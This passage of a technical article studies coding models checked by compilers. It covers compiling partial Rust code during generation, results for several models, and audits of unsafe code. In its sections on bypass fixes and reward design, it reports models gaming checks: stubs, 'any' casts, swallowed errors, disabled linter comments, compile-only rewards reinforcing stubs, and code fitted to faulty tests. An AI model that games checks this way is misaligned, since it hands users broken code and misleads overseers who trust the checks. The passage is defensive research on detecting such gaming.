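const fn hole_val<T>() -> T { panic!() }
```

This function would panic if it ran, but the tool only compiles the sealed program. The compiler checks a call to `hole_val()` against the function's declaration, which allows it to return a value of any type `T`.

The second placeholder, `hole_div()`, is a bare `panic!()`, so the compiler treats any code after it as unreachable. The sealor uses it where code that the model hasn't written yet could fix an apparent error. Suppose the model is writing the body of a loop and has just moved a string out of a variable. Rust rejects such a loop unless the body puts a new value into the variable before the next iteration, and the model may be about to write that line. Placing `hole_div()` at the end of the unfinished body rules out a next iteration, so the compiler doesn't report the missing value, but it still reports any error within the first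 iteration. The sealor also uses `hole_div()` to fill in a missing `else` branch. If a function call breaks off partway through its arguments, the sealor gets the expected number of arguments from the compiler and fills the gaps with `hole_val()`.

Placeholders can't handle every error that later code might remove. A call to a function that doesn't exist yet causes an error, but the model may define the function further down, as in the `isPalindrome` example. The tool waits until the file is complete before reporting such errors.

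The compiler runs while the model writes. As soon as one check ends, the next begins on the newest version of the text. If the compiler finds an error, the tool interrupts the model, adds the unfinished text and the compiler's error message to the prompt, and has the model start its answer again. This requires only the model's output text, so it works with commercial models. The sealor has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 600,000 in the part of the Rust compiler that it reuses.

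### Completeness and soundness

A perfect checker would accept an unfinished program exactly when some continuation makes it valid. Let *L* be the set of valid programs, *c* an unfinished program, *cw* the same program with the text *w* added, and *S*(*c*) the sealed version. The sealor can fall short of perfection in two ways, and each has a corresponding guarantee:

- **Completeness:** if *cw* is in *L* for some *w*, then *S*(*c*) is in *L*. The checker never rejects a program that the model could still finish correctly.
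- **Soundness:** if *S*(*c*) is in *L*, then *cw* is in *L* for some *w*. The checker never accepts a dead end.

(This is soundness of a checker, a different property from the soundness of a Rust interface.)

For languages with rich rules, no algorithm can in general guarantee both soundness (catching every dead end) and completeness (never rejecting good code). Constrained decoding depends on soundness because it can't take back a token, and the TypeScript results show how much incompleteness also hurts it. Generative compilation can tolerate a missed dead end, since a later check or the final compilation will find the error. A false alarm does more harm because it makes the model discard good code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore aimed for completeness everywhere and for soundness where it took little extra work.

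They proved two results for Featherweight Rust, a miniature language that David Pearce published in 2021, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Featherweight Rust has moves, copies, borrows and lifetimes, but no branches, loops or functions.

The first result is that the sealor for this language is complete for any text. The proof covers each kind of unfinished statement. In each case, the sealor keeps only parts that the compiler would also have to check, under the same conditions, in any finished version, so those parts are valid if a valid finished version exists. The placeholder adds no new requirement.

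The second result is that the sealor is sound at statement boundaries, directly after a semicolon. At that point the sealed program is one possible way to finish the text, so if the compiler accepts it, a valid continuation exists. Between boundaries the sealor can miss a dead end. For example, if the model is halfway through writing the name of a variable whose value has already been moved, the sealor drops the partial name, so the compiler can't detect the error until the name is complete.

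The work in Lean also exposed mistakes in the published rules of Featherweight Rust. One rule did not cover the case where the right-hand side of an assignment moves away the pointer on the left.

There is no such proof for real Rust. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give an informal argument for each language feature, supported by 329 tests of the software. They chose not to base a proof on an existing formal model of Rust, because the proof would hold for the actual compiler only if the model matched the compiler, and Rust keeps changing. Any of the arguments could be wrong for some unusual combination of features.

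The results for Featherweight Rust are also limited, because they assume a compiler that accepts all valid programs and no others. The real compiler comes close but has known holes. The results cover only whether a program is accepted or rejected. There is no proof that an error message describes a fault in the text the model wrote rather than a side effect of sealing, although in practice the messages seemed to.

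### The experiment with seven models

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four open-weight models. They ran each model without compiler feedback, with feedback after each complete output, and with feedback during writing. When giving feedback during writing, the tool could restart the model mid-output up to ten times before it switched to feedback after complete outputs. Both kinds of feedback allowed the same total number of attempts.

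In the first task, the models translated single C files into Rust. The files came from CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 translation tasks. The researchers excluded the projects that GPT 5.3 Codex and Opus 4.8 could solve without feedback, which left 20. For the tests, the other files in each project came from a reference solution. The second task consisted of 30 small programs, each using a library whose interface had changed in the previous six months, so the models' knowledge of it was probably out of date. Each model did both tasks twice.

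Averaged over all models and both tasks, 13.1% of outputs failed to compile with feedback during writing, compared with 20.7% with ordinary feedback and 65.9% with none. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models and the weakest.

| Model and task | Fails to compile: no feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing | Passes tests: no feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing |
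|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, translation | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 35.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, translation | 85.5% | 36.0% | 35.1% | 8.3% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, changed libraries | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
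| Qwen 3.5 9B, changed libraries | 90.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having compiler feedback at all. Feedback during writing further reduced compilation errors in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, significantly in nine, and the remaining combination was a tie. Kimi K2.7 had the largest gain in working translations, passing the tests in 53.9% of cases instead of 39.9%. Qwen 3.5 9B gained almost nothing. It often repeated the same faulty opening after a restart, and needed more than ten restarts in 41% of its tasks, compared with 2% for GPT 5.3 Codex.

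The tool did find errors early. In a separate test on 961 faulty files, it reported the median error three lines after the place the compiler marks in the finished file. The slowest reports mostly concerned missing names, because the tool had to wait in case the model defined them later. Reports during writing contained 5.5 messages on average, fewer than half as many as reports on finished files. In one run, Opus 4.8 created a reference to a temporary value that was about to disappear, and the tool caught this on the fourth line of a 32-line function.

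Feedback during writing also added less time than ordinary feedback, an average of 135 seconds per output instead of 233, compared with no feedback. With only one to three restarts, however, ordinary feedback produced more compiling programs because each round showed the model all the errors at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which probably make fewer compilation errors and would leave less for early feedback to improve. The experiment also used a fixed procedure to determine when to compile, so it doesn't show how much an agent that chooses when to compile would gain.

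### How many of the compiling programs work

In the translation task, programs written by Opus 4.8 compiled far more often with feedback. The published compilation and test-pass rates can show whether the additional programs also worked. Both rates are shares of all generated outputs, and the translation figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 228. A program has to compile before it can pass a test, so dividing the test-pass rate by the compilation rate gives the share of compiling programs that pass. The counts and shares below are this report's own calculations.

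| Opus 4.8, translation | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 110 (48.2%) | 211 (92.5%) | 222 (97.4%) |
| Passed the tests | 73 (32.0%) | 139 (61.0%) | 142 (62.3%) |
| Share of compiling programs that passed | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Compiled but failed the tests | 37 | 72 | 80 |

In every condition, about two thirds of the programs that compiled were also correct. Programs that compiled only because of feedback therefore seem to have been correct about as often as the others. This is partly good news, because the share would have dropped sharply if the model had satisfied the compiler by deleting whatever code caused errors.

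But compiler feedback did not make a program that compiled more likely to be correct. With feedback during writing, 80 of the 86 remaining failures compiled, so removing the last six compilation errors could raise the success rate by less than three percentage points. The number of wrong programs that compiled also more than doubled, from 37 to 80, and these would look acceptable to somebody who has a compiler but no tests.

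GPT 5.3 Codex shows the same pattern, with shares of 66%, 63% and 63%. For Qwen 3.5 9B, only about half of the translations that compiled with feedback were right. The share for Opus 4.8 was much higher on the changed libraries, between 87% and 91%. Those programs were short, and the prompt included their tests.

The share was higher still in Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, where 854 of the 872 programs that passed the type checker after the agent's edits (97.9%) also passed every test. They link this to a popular belief among programmers that code that type-checks probably works, but they also point out how much the experiment's design helped. Each program had worked until they planted one error in it, so the agent could restore a correct program by undoing that change. The agent also saw the test results. A model that translates a whole file has to write all of the logic itself, and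 type checking verifies little of it.

*Trellis*, the system that Du and colleagues built, gives similar results for agents working on real projects. They changed about 3,500 lines in each of two compilers, Clang for C and C++ and `tsc` for TypeScript, so that the compilers could read code as the agent wrote it. The modified compilers report an error only when later code can no longer remove it, with one rare exception in TypeScript. That exception caused the compiler to wrongly reject 2 of 2,565 files. After an error, the model usually resumes from an earlier point in the same edit, such as the end of a statement.

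With *Trellis*, the share of changed files that compiled rose from 84.4% to 94.9% for the weakest of the three models and from 96.3% to 98.9% for the strongest. The average share of tests passed rose from 61.2% to 68.0% for the weakest model and from 73.4% to 75.4% for the strongest. The share of tasks that the agents solved completely did not change significantly for any model.

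## Fixes that satisfy the type checker and defeat its purpose

Many programs that compile but fail their tests contain ordinary logic errors. Others fail because of how the model removed a compiler error. Strict languages all provide ways to bypass their own checks, and a repair loop that stops once the code compiles accepts a bypass as readily as a real fix. The table groups these bypasses by what happens to the check.

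| Effect of the repair | Rust | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the check off | `unsafe` block, raw pointer, `transmute` | `any`, `as`, `// @ts-ignore` | `Any`, `cast`, `# type: ignore` |
| Moves the check to run time | `RefCell`, `unwrap()`, indexing | throwing an error if a value is missing | `assert` |
| Changes what the program does | needless `clone()`, stub, discarded `Result` | stub, empty `catch` | stub, `except: pass` |

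All of these devices also have legitimate uses, so finding one in a patch doesn't prove that the patch is wrong.

### Switching the check off

In TypeScript, a value of type `any` can go anywhere, and the compiler allows any operation on it. The keyword `as`, called a cast, makes the compiler treat a value as having a given type, without converting or testing it. With these two, text passes as a number:

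```ts
const n: number = "seven" as any;
console.log(n + 1);   // prints "seven1"
```

Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, and a separate tool such as mypy checks them. The comment in `n: int = "seven"  # type: ignore` suppresses that tool's errors for one line. Using `any` can hide errors beyond the line where it appears, because a value computed from an `any` value usually has type `any` too.

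In Rust, a model can silence the borrow checker with a raw pointer. Applied to `fmt_msg`, the function that strips a message's header and formats the rest for a log, the repair looks like this:

```rust
let tag: *const str = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
msg.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
let prio = unsafe { &*tag }.starts_with("HIGH");
```

A raw pointer has no lifetime, so the compiler no longer connects `tag` with `msg`, and the program compiles. Suppose the header is four bytes long and the message is `HIGHdisk failing`. After `drain`, `tag` refers to the text `disk`, so the third line doesn't find `HIGH`. The log then reads `false 1: disk failing`, which makes an urgent message look routine.

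AddressSanitizer would report nothing, because the string still owns the memory that `tag` points to. Miri would report an error because `drain` has overwritten borrowed text, but only if a test runs this function. A test with a low-priority message would pass, because `disk` doesn't start with `HIGH` and `false` happens to be the correct result.

An unsafe block is legitimate where safe Rust can't do the job and the programmer can state why the operation is safe. A cast in TypeScript is reasonable directly after a test that establishes the type in a way the compiler can't follow. Suppressing a warning is right if the warning is false. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a tool for handling Java warnings, first checks whether a warning is genuine. If not, it prefers to suppress only that warning, because a suppression that covers a whole class can hide other problems, including some in code not yet written.

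Often a truthful type removes the error without any escape hatch. *Opera* (2026), a system in which a second model criticises a coding agent's work, gives an example from Proton's mail software. A function had to check whether an arbitrary string was one of the built-in mailbox labels. TypeScript gave the list of labels a narrower type than `string`, so it refused to search the list for an ordinary string. Casting the string to `any` would have silenced the error. The critic instead suggested declaring the list as what it also is, a list of strings:

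```ts
const ids: readonly string[] = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
ids.includes(labelID)
```

The compiler would still object if someone later passed a number to this search. After a cast to `any`, it would not.

### Moving the check to run time

Rust's `RefCell` wraps a value and keeps track of borrows while the program runs. A model can use it to get the earlier example of the growing vector past the compiler:

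```rust
let v = RefCell::new(vec![1, 2, 3]);
let first = v.borrow();
v.borrow_mut().push(4);   // panics
println!("{}", first[0]);
```

The conflict remains, and the third line now stops the program. That protects the memory, and anybody would notice the problem in four lines of code. In a large program, the two borrows may sit in different functions and overlap only on a rare path that the compiler would have checked but a test probably won't cover.

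Calling `unwrap()` on an optional value satisfies Rust's type checker, but the program panics if the value is missing. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* used Claude Sonnet 4 to fix compilation errors in code that four tools had translated from C programs with known memory bugs. The model repaired some faulty uses of optional pointers by inserting `unwrap()` calls. One tool, C2Rust-analyze, removed 39 of the 87 bugs in the programs whose translations compiled, but in at least 27 of those 39 cases the program simply panics instead. Across all four tools, the translations added explicit error handling, such as a bounds check, for 63 of the 236 removed bugs.

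A new panic can also cause trouble where Rust and C call each other. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* counts 46 cases in which a panic could pass from Rust into C code, which it classes as undefined behaviour. Rust versions released since September 2024 instead stop the program when a panic reaches an ordinary boundary between the two languages.

`RefCell` is the normal choice for some data structures whose parts refer to one another, because the borrow checker can't verify those references. `unwrap()` makes sense in tests, or where a missing value would mean the program is already broken and should stop. In other cases, a function can return the error to its caller, and `get` can read a list without panicking if the index is out of range.

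### Changing what the program does

Another way to get `fmt_msg` to compile is to clone the message and strip the clone:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
let mut body = msg.clone();
body.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
let lines = body.lines().count();
format!("{prio} {lines}: {body}")
```

The log line is now right (`true 1: disk failing`), but the function was also supposed to strip the header from the caller's string, and the header is still there. If the caller forwards the message, the recipient gets `HIGHdisk failing`. Sanitizers and Miri report nothing because this version contains no unsafe code and no undefined behaviour. A test that compares only the returned text also passes.

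The correct repair also makes a copy, but of the header, which the function only reads. The model instead copied the text that the function has to change. A needless clone that the program never modifies only wastes time and memory.

Stubs are cruder. A stub is a function with the right signature and no real content, and it compiles whatever was wrong with the original body:

```rust
fn is_expired(_cert: &Certificate) -> bool { false }
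```

Programmers often use `todo!()` as the body of an unfinished function. The function then panics when called, so nobody can mistake it for a finished one.

Rust functions that can fail usually return a `Result`, and the compiler warns if the caller ignores it. Writing `let _ = file.write_all(&data);` silences the warning, and the program continues as if it had saved the data. This is acceptable if the failure doesn't matter, for instance when a program can't delete a temporary file. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a Python example of a worse case, slightly shortened here:

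```python
def process(data):
    try:
        persist(data)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

Whether or not `persist` stores the data, the caller receives the same answer.

### Kernel programs that pass the verifier

Linux can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the running kernel, for example to trace file access or filter network traffic. Before one runs, a verifier in the kernel checks that it stays within its memory and will finish. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust with Aya, a library whose types prevent many mistakes that the verifier can't detect. For example, a C program can pass the kernel a buffer and the wrong size for it, but the corresponding Aya function takes the size from the buffer's type.

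Every model tested wrote programs that passed the verifier but bypassed Aya's types. Some programs used `transmute`, which reinterprets the bytes of one type as another, to turn the number of a kernel function into a callable pointer. Of 152 translations, ten either recreated raw C-style calls in this way or copied a fixed number of bytes from a string that might be shorter. Another 21 discarded the result of a call that can fail. Nearly half of the 152 read their settings with a raw memory read instead of Aya's typed function, so a tool configured to watch a single process could silently run with its built-in default.

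Dasu and colleagues responded by adding three kinds of check:

- **Lint rules** in the compiler reject unnecessary unsafe blocks, unsafe blocks without a written justification, and blocks with more than one unsafe operation.
- **A rule-based analyser** searches the source code for violations of 11 rules, which cover the shortcuts above.
- **A formal comparison** turns the compiled C and Rust programs into formulas that describe their outputs for every input. A solver then searches for an input on which the outputs differ. If none exists, the programs are equivalent.

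The model receives the failures and tries again, unless it concludes that a difference comes from a bug in the C original. The table covers 51 programs and compares agents working alone with the same agents using these checks. All the translations compiled.

| Model | Alone: passes the kernel's verifier | Alone: passes every check | With HEIMDALL: passes every check | Unsafe operations per program, alone / with HEIMDALL |
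|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 12% | 98% | 19.7 / 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 10% | 96% | 18.0 / 17.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 6% | 69% | 6.3 / 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 4% | 78% | 26.4 / 26.7 |

These figures overstate how badly the agents working alone performed. The agents hadn't seen the rules, and some violations break Aya's conventions without causing a fault. Between 78% and 88% of their translations also failed the formal comparison, but some of those failures concerned only where a program stored its data. The figures do establish that acceptance by two strict checkers was little evidence that a translation would pass the others.

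The rules and the formal comparison catch different faults. The comparison assumes that every kernel function the program calls succeeds, so it can't distinguish a program that handles an error from one that discards it. The rule about discarded results catches the latter.

Some faults escape both type checking and comparison with the original program. Dasu and colleagues planted one bug in each of 16 programs, and HEIMDALL found 13. In one of the three it missed, the C program sent out a whole record, including private kernel addresses, when it should have sent only the public part. The model reproduced this behavior with proper Aya types, so the translation broke no rule and matched the original exactly.

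### Evidence from TypeScript and Python projects

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted ways of bypassing type checks in 545 type-related TypeScript pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five coding agents and 269 by people. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per request on average, compared with 0.24 for people. They also used casts more often, as well as the `!` operator, which makes the compiler assume that a value isn't missing.

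The ninefold difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares averages per request, not per line, and a few very large requests can dominate those averages. The agents used more of every type feature that Lee and colleagues counted, including the useful ones, which suggests that their requests involved more type-related code overall. The agents also differed widely. GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, while Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed. All the data dates from 2025 or earlier.

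Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and rejected 42.6%, compared with 25.3% accepted and 2.6% rejected for human requests. They suggest that the higher acceptance rate for agents may mean reviewers are letting type problems through. However, most of the human requests had apparently received no decision. Among requests with a decision, the acceptance rates work out to about 52% for agents and 91% for people.

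*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a larger study of pull requests from the same collection, found no general decline in quality. It searched nearly 9,000 requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as passwords written into the code. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The search didn't cover `any`, casts or suppressed errors, so its results don't contradict the findings on `any`.

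Parris compared how often errors were discarded in 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, in the same three languages. An automatic scanner found 0.435 serious cases of concealed failure per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The scanner uses rules of thumb, and some cases it flags may be intentional.

There is little evidence about Python's own escape hatches. Kraishan's study includes Python but not `type: ignore` comments, and Lee and colleagues looked only at TypeScript. But *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop that accepts a model's annotations as soon as mypy reports no errors. With mypy's usual settings, a model could pass that test by annotating everything as `Any`.

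### Why models take these shortcuts

Models produce these fixes partly because of the material they learn from. Unsafe blocks are common in published Rust code, and *AdaTrans* suggests that models copy the habit when the borrow checker rejects their first attempt. Training by trial and error can strengthen such habits if the reward depends only on whether the code compiles. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an agent that repairs failed builds.

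In the training method they used, GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt receives a reward *R*, and the training strengthens or weakens the behaviour behind it in proportion to

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In a hypothetical group of eight attempts, two are correct repairs, three are stubs that compile, and three don't compile. The table compares a reward for compilation alone with the layered reward that Li and colleagues propose, which gives half the reward for compiling and half for behaving the same as the developers' own repair.

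| Attempt | *R*, compilation only | *A* | *R*, layered | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Stub | 1 | +0.77 | 0.5 | +0.16 |
| Doesn't compile | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.12 |

The simple reward reinforces stubs as strongly as real repairs. Under the layered reward, a correct repair counts nine times as much as a stub, but this protection works only if the group contains a correct repair. In a group of four stubs and four failures, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the stubs' lower reward, so each stub receives +1 under both schemes.

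When Li and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the share of repairs that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, and correctness didn't improve. With the layered reward and two other changes to training, the share of repairs that compiled and were correct rose from 38.5% to 53.5%. Another language model judged correctness by comparing each patch with the developers' repair, so these figures depend on its judgement.

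A model can exploit a feedback loop without further training. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases as feedback and found that even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Some tools are designed to favor code that compiles. C2SaferRust, one of the tools in *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, makes a function safer step by step, but after five failed attempts to compile the result, it restores the unsafe version, which still contains the original bug.

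### Rules, counts and reviewers

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model not to use escape hatches, as RustAssistant's prompt does, but models may not reliably follow such instructions. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents ignored explicit instructions about logging 67% of the time. Logging differs from type safety, and models may follow a ban more reliably than a request to add something. Still, a rule that the build enforces works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

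Rust provides such a rule with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. At the top of a library, it makes the compiler reject every unsafe block in that library, and code further down can't override it. The rule would block the raw-pointer version of `fmt_msg` but accept the version that strips a clone. It also permits `RefCell`, as well as `Box::leak`, which keeps a value in memory until the program ends so that references to it stay valid. Code that has to call C directly can't use the rule.

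Lint rules can cover more. Rust's linter, Clippy, can reject `unwrap()`, unchecked indexing and `let _ =` on a result that matters, and the usual linter for TypeScript can ban `any` and `@ts-ignore`. But a model can get the same effect with code that the rules don't ban. If a project forbids `any`, for example, the model can write `order as unknown as Invoice`, which forces one type into another just as effectively. Agents can also add a comment that disables the linter, so the final check should reject such comments and use settings that the agent can't edit. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules can't account for shortcuts they haven't seen.

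TypeScript allows a further check on repairs that should change only types. The compiler removes types when it produces JavaScript, so its output should be the same before and after such a repair, apart from comments. A difference means the repair changed more than types. Comparing the outputs would expose a stub or a discarded error, but not a cast, because the compiler removes casts too.

Counting unsafe operations is a poor measure of safety. In the HEIMDALL experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 19.7 unsafe operations per program both with and without the checks, while the share of its translations that passed every check rose from 12% to 98%. GPT-5.4 had far fewer unsafe operations, mainly because it put the unsafe call that reads kernel memory in one function and called that function repeatedly. Other models wrote out the unsafe call each time, so ten reads counted as ten operations instead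 of one, although the program did the same thing. A count can still be useful within one project, where a sudden increase shows a reviewer where to look.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 69% thought line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with code from agents, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 12% relied on another AI tool for review.

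A separate model can help, as the mailbox example shows, and it can find faults at scale. Momeu and Sen built an auditing agent that found 284 defects in 16 widely used Rust libraries, 225 of them undefined behaviour. But AI reviewers may be weaker on questions of purpose, which matter most for a patch such as the cloned `fmt_msg`. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 139 pull requests that both people and AI tools had reviewed, and in 78% of them the AI had missed a substantive concern that a person then raised. These pull requests contained written instructions for coding agents, not program code, and the figure doesn't measure how often people missed something the AI noticed. A human or AI reviewer can find the fault in the cloned version only by knowing that the function is supposed to change the caller's own string.

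## Errors behind unsafe blocks, which the compiler does not check

Code that calls C or controls hardware needs unsafe blocks, and a large program such as the Rust version of the JavaScript runtime Bun can contain many. Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour, reports some of the resulting errors when a test triggers them, and a repair loop can use these reports much like compiler errors. Other errors appear only when a program uses a library in a way its developers didn't expect.

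### Three repairs for undefined behaviour

The function `first`, introduced earlier as an example of an unsound interface, returns the first byte of a list without a bounds check. When a test calls it with an empty list, Miri reports undefined behaviour. Here are three ways to repair it:

```rust
// Replace the unsafe operation with a safe one
fn first(v: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    v[0]
}

// Add an assertion
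fn first(v: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    assert!(!v.is_empty());
    unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(0) }
}

// Change the logic
fn first(v: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    v.first().copied()
}
```

Miri accepts all of these repairs. With safe indexing or the assertion, an empty list causes a panic, which isn't undefined behaviour. The version with changed logic returns an optional value, so every caller has to decide what to do when there is no first byte. That is the better repair if empty lists are normal input, but a panic is reasonable if an empty list means the program has already gone wrong.

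Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience*, built a system called RustBrain around these three repairs, with a separate agent for each. It works as follows:

1. Miri runs the faulty program and reports its errors.
2. A language model examines the code around the unsafe operations and drafts several plans, which use the repair agents in different orders.
3. The agents carry out a plan step by step, and Miri counts the remaining errors after each step.
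4. If a step makes things worse, RustBrain returns to the version with the fewest errors.
5. RustBrain records whether the plan satisfied Miri, whether it kept the program's meaning and how long it took, and uses this record when it plans repairs for similar errors.

RustBrain can also look up earlier repairs in a knowledge base. To find similar code, it converts the program to a syntax tree and removes the parts unrelated to the unsafe operations.

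Jiang and colleagues saw repairs in which the number of errors kept growing, for example from 1 to 3, 4, 6 and 9. In another repair, it went from 3 to 1, 5, 2 and finally 0. A tool that returns to the original code after every setback, as RustAssistant does when it gets stuck, would prevent the growth in the first example but lose the progress in the second. Returning to the best version so far is a compromise, and in the second example RustBrain would resume from the version with one error.

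### How AkiraRust chooses the next step

In February 2026 several of the same researchers published a successor that makes its plan during the repair. *AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. Its states include the three repairs, a search of the knowledge base, a rollback, success and giving up. Each repair agent has a fast mode, which makes a quick attempt, and a slow mode, which reasons step by step about ownership and lifetimes.

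Experiments with RustBrain suggested that the best agent depends on the error. In a case of atomic access (an operation on shared memory that other threads can't interrupt), the assertion and logic agents were each effective 60% of the time and the replacement agent 20%. In a case of mismatched sizes, the replacement agent did best, at 43% against 29% for each of the others. These figures are rough because each case had only 10 to 14 rounds. The mode also matters, since fast mode repaired 92% of simple defects but needed several attempts at complex ones and took more than three times as long.

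After each step, AkiraRust computes a score for how wrong the code still is:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢ gᵢ*(*fᵢ*(*t*))

Here *fᵢ*(*t*) measures the errors of category *i* after step *t*. The five categories are unchecked operations, global data, calls to other languages, low-level control and concurrency. The weight *wᵢ* reflects how frequent and severe the category's errors have been in past repairs, and the function *gᵢ* smooths the measurements over time, so a persistent error counts for more than a brief one. AkiraRust goes back to an earlier version of the code if the score jumps or passes a threshold, and tests whether the code still does what it should if the score settles.

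In one complex case, AkiraRust finished after calling seven agents, while RustBrain needed 23 calls. With rollback switched off, AkiraRust kept building on a faulty change until it reached its limit and failed.

### How AkiraRust's correctness was judged

Both systems worked on Miri's own test cases, small programs that contain undefined behaviour on purpose.

| System | Accepted by Miri | Judged to keep the intended behaviour |
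|---|---|---|
| RustBrain with GPT-4 | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-5 alone | 75% | typically 25–50% for models alone |
| AkiraRust | 100% | about 92% |

Jiang and colleagues call the second model GPT-5, but their bibliography lists the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so the full model might have done better. Passing Miri is weak evidence that a repair is right, since about 15% of the RustBrain repairs that passed had changed the program's meaning.

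It is hard to say what a program "should" do if someone wrote it only to be wrong. Consider one that requests a byte of memory at any address and later frees it as if it had requested an even address:

```rust
let p = alloc(Layout::from_size_align_unchecked(1, 1));
dealloc(p, Layout::from_size_align_unchecked(1, 2));
```

Changing the 2 to a 1 removes the error that Miri reports, and so does changing the last 1 on the first line to a 2. In a real program, only the second repair would be right if other code relied on the even address, and the two lines don't show whether any does.

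For RustBrain, the researchers judged the meaning of repairs by comparing them with developers' repairs, and they acknowledge that this was somewhat subjective. AkiraRust instead uses an agent that guesses the intended behaviour from the repaired code, produces several variants of the repair and generates unit tests. It accepts the repair if at least one variant passes all the tests. This is lenient, because the tests are based on the agent's guess and the variant that passes may not be the repair itself.

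Jiang and colleagues report that this agent was right 85% of the time. Their detailed results, converted here to counts out of 100, are less reassuring:

| | Agent rejects the code | Agent accepts the code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 78 | 10 |
| Correct code | 5 | 7 |

Most of the code in this sample was faulty, and the agent scored well mainly by rejecting it. Ten of the 17 pieces it accepted were faulty, and it rejected five of the 12 correct pieces. At that rate it would have accepted at most 58% of AkiraRust's repairs even if all were correct, but it accepted about 92%. The agent must therefore have behaved differently on the final repairs, so we can't infer from its 85% accuracy how many of them were correct.

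AkiraRust also uses the agent's tests to guide the repair, so the faulty repairs that remain are those the agent fails to catch. Suppose that half of all attempts are right and the agent makes mistakes at the rates in the table. Out of 100 attempts, it would accept 29 correct ones and 6 faulty ones, so about one in six accepted repairs would be wrong. The large gap between AkiraRust and the models working alone suggests that the system helps, but the 92% is a rate of plausible patches, some of which may be wrong.

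### A use-after-free in safe Rust

All of these repairs started from a program that already triggered the error. An unsound interface may have no such program. The earlier example of `ssh2`, the library for secure remote login, shows why. Its function `auth_methods` asks a server which login methods a user may choose and returns them as text, such as `publickey,password`. In essence, its declaration is:

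```rust
fn auth_methods(&self, username: &str) -> Result<&str, Error>
```

Momeu and Sen break it with this program (condensed here):

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
// `session` is an open connection to a server
let methods = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
println!("{methods}");
```

The second call frees the buffer that `methods` points into, so the last line may print the old text or something else entirely.

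The declaration of `auth_methods` specifies only that the returned text borrows from the session, so the borrow checker makes sure that the session outlives the text. However, the text is valid only until the next call. The compiler accepts a second call while the text is still in use because `auth_methods` takes a shared reference to the session (`&self`), and Rust allows any number of those at once. The earlier program with the growing vector failed to compile because `push` requires a mutable reference. If `auth_methods` required one too, the compiler would also reject this program. That would be enough only if a program could never hold two handles to the same session. Returning a copy of the text is safe either way.

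AddressSanitizer reports the error when these lines run. But a library's own tests normally use it as intended, and Miri can't run the C code. Fuzzers for Rust libraries can generate sequences of calls from function declarations, but they leave out libraries that depend on foreign code. To find the bug, somebody has to read the Rust and C code together, work out the rule that the Rust types don't express, and write a program that breaks that rule. Momeu and Sen reported the bug to the maintainers, who had not fixed it by 24 November 2026.

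### What agents find when they audit a library

Momeu and Sen measured how well language models do this work by having agents audit `git2`, the Rust wrapper for a C library that implements the version-control system Git. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They could read the code and the internet and run programs under Miri and several sanitizers, but they had no fuzzer or static analyser. Momeu and Sen ran eight setups with different instructions three times each, and the 24 audits cost $87 in total.

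The agents filed 838 findings. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, rated them without being told which setup each came from. It rated only one false, a report of a panic that the function's documentation already described. It rated 46 others trivial and left nine undecided.

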